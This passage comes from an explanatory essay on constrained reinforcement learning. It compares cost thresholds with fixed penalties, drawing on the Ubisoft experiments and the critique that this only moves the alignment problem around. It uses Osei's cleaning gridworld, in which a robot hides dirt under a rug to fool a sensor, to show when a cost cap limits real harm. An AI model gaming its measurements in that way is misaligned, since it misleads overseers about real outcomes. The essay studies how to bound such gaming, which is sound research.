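The procedure fails worst when the cost function omits a harm. Suppose a fourth route, with a return of 7, runs through a building site, and the cost function counts only pedestrians on public paths. The robot takes this route at a budget of zero and earns more than the required 6, so the designer stops at the first attempt. Searching for the lowest budget at which the agent is useful systematically favours whichever useful behaviour has the harm that the cost function most underestimates.

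### Whether thresholds are easier to specify

Roy and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that thresholds are easier to set than penalties. They worked at the games company Ubisoft, where designers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy 99 per cent of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement:

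| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and performed well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The same grid for five requirements would take 16,807 runs. Roy and colleagues instead specified the desired rates as thresholds and let the multipliers adjust.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards thresholds. A finer or more adaptive search might have found good penalties, and the agents with five limits trained for 10 million steps, while those in the one- and two-penalty searches trained for 3 million. The agents with five limits also needed the extra requirement to reach the goal. Still, the number of penalty combinations grows so fast that these advantages probably don't explain the whole difference. Ramirez and colleagues add that a threshold is in the same units as the requirement, so it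 carries over more naturally from one model or task to another.

This evidence concerns designers who already know what rate they want. In a video game, the character's designer can simply pick one, and it matters little whether the figure for lava is 99 or 98 per cent. For a robot among pedestrians, choosing the rate is the difficult part. Roy and colleagues say that appropriate thresholds can be hard to set by intuition, and their remedy makes the number easier to understand but no easier to justify.

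Critics of constrained learning object that, in Ray and colleagues' words, it "is simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", since someone still has to write the cost function. Ray and colleagues suggest that designers learn costs from human judgements. They also conjecture, but don't test, that separating what an agent should do from what it should avoid may reduce the data needed to learn either.

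Both sides seem largely right, because they are talking about different steps. A threshold spares designers from guessing which penalty will produce a known level of measured cost, but it doesn't ensure that the cost measures the right harm. A designer who finds the threshold easy to write down may give that question too little attention.

### When a cap on measured cost limits real harm

What a threshold can guarantee depends on what its cost function measures, as a small experiment shows. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, which is the real task, or hide it under a rug. Over 20 layouts, a program that always hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and removed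 nothing, while one that always used the bin scored 23.9 and removed 3.6 pieces on average.

Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each piece of dirt the robot covers, and 1 more if it is still holding a piece when the episode ends. Each piece that disappears from the sensor's view has been hidden, held to the end or put in the bin, so in every episode

apparent cleaning = real cleaning + cost

If a hard limit keeps the cost at or below K, real cleaning is at least apparent cleaning minus K. When all four pieces seem to have gone, a limit of 1 guarantees that at least three are in the bin, and a limit of 4 guarantees nothing. The identity also holds for averages, so if the average cost is limited to d, average real cleaning is at most d below average apparent cleaning. The designer in this environment therefore knows that, for a given amount of apparent cleaning, tightening the threshold by one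 unit raises the guaranteed minimum of real cleaning by one unit.

Osei's experiment used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost rather than such a limit, and it covered a single layout. The robot trained without the penalty hid two pieces of dirt and removed none, while the robot trained with it removed two and hid none. The second robot also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Osei describes the second robot's behaviour as free of both tricks, but it still had a cost of 1, which means it ended the episode holding a piece of dirt.

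The guarantee depends on the cost covering every way in which appearance and reality can differ. Osei points out that the identity could fail if the robot could carry several pieces at once, or if one action could both help and harm the real task. An exact identity is more than a designer needs, however. A cap on a measured cost C limits a real harm H whenever

H ≤ aC + b

for every policy the agent might learn, with a and b fixed. Keeping the average of C at or below d then keeps the average of H at or below ad + b. The number b is the harm that can occur with no measured cost at all, and no threshold reduces it. For the robot that cuts through the building site, b includes every accident there.

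The multiplier a is just as important, and the designer may not be able to estimate it from past records. Suppose one close pass in 10,000 has injured someone and the delivery robot makes 8 close passes a day, which gives 0.0008 injuries a day. If the designer lowers the limit to 4, the robot may drive faster to make up the lost time, and perhaps three in 10,000 of its remaining close passes will cause an injury. The daily rate would then rise to 0.0012 injuries, even though the number of close passes had halved. To rely on the limit, the designer needs a value of a that also holds for the faster robot, or a second limit on its speed near pedestrians.
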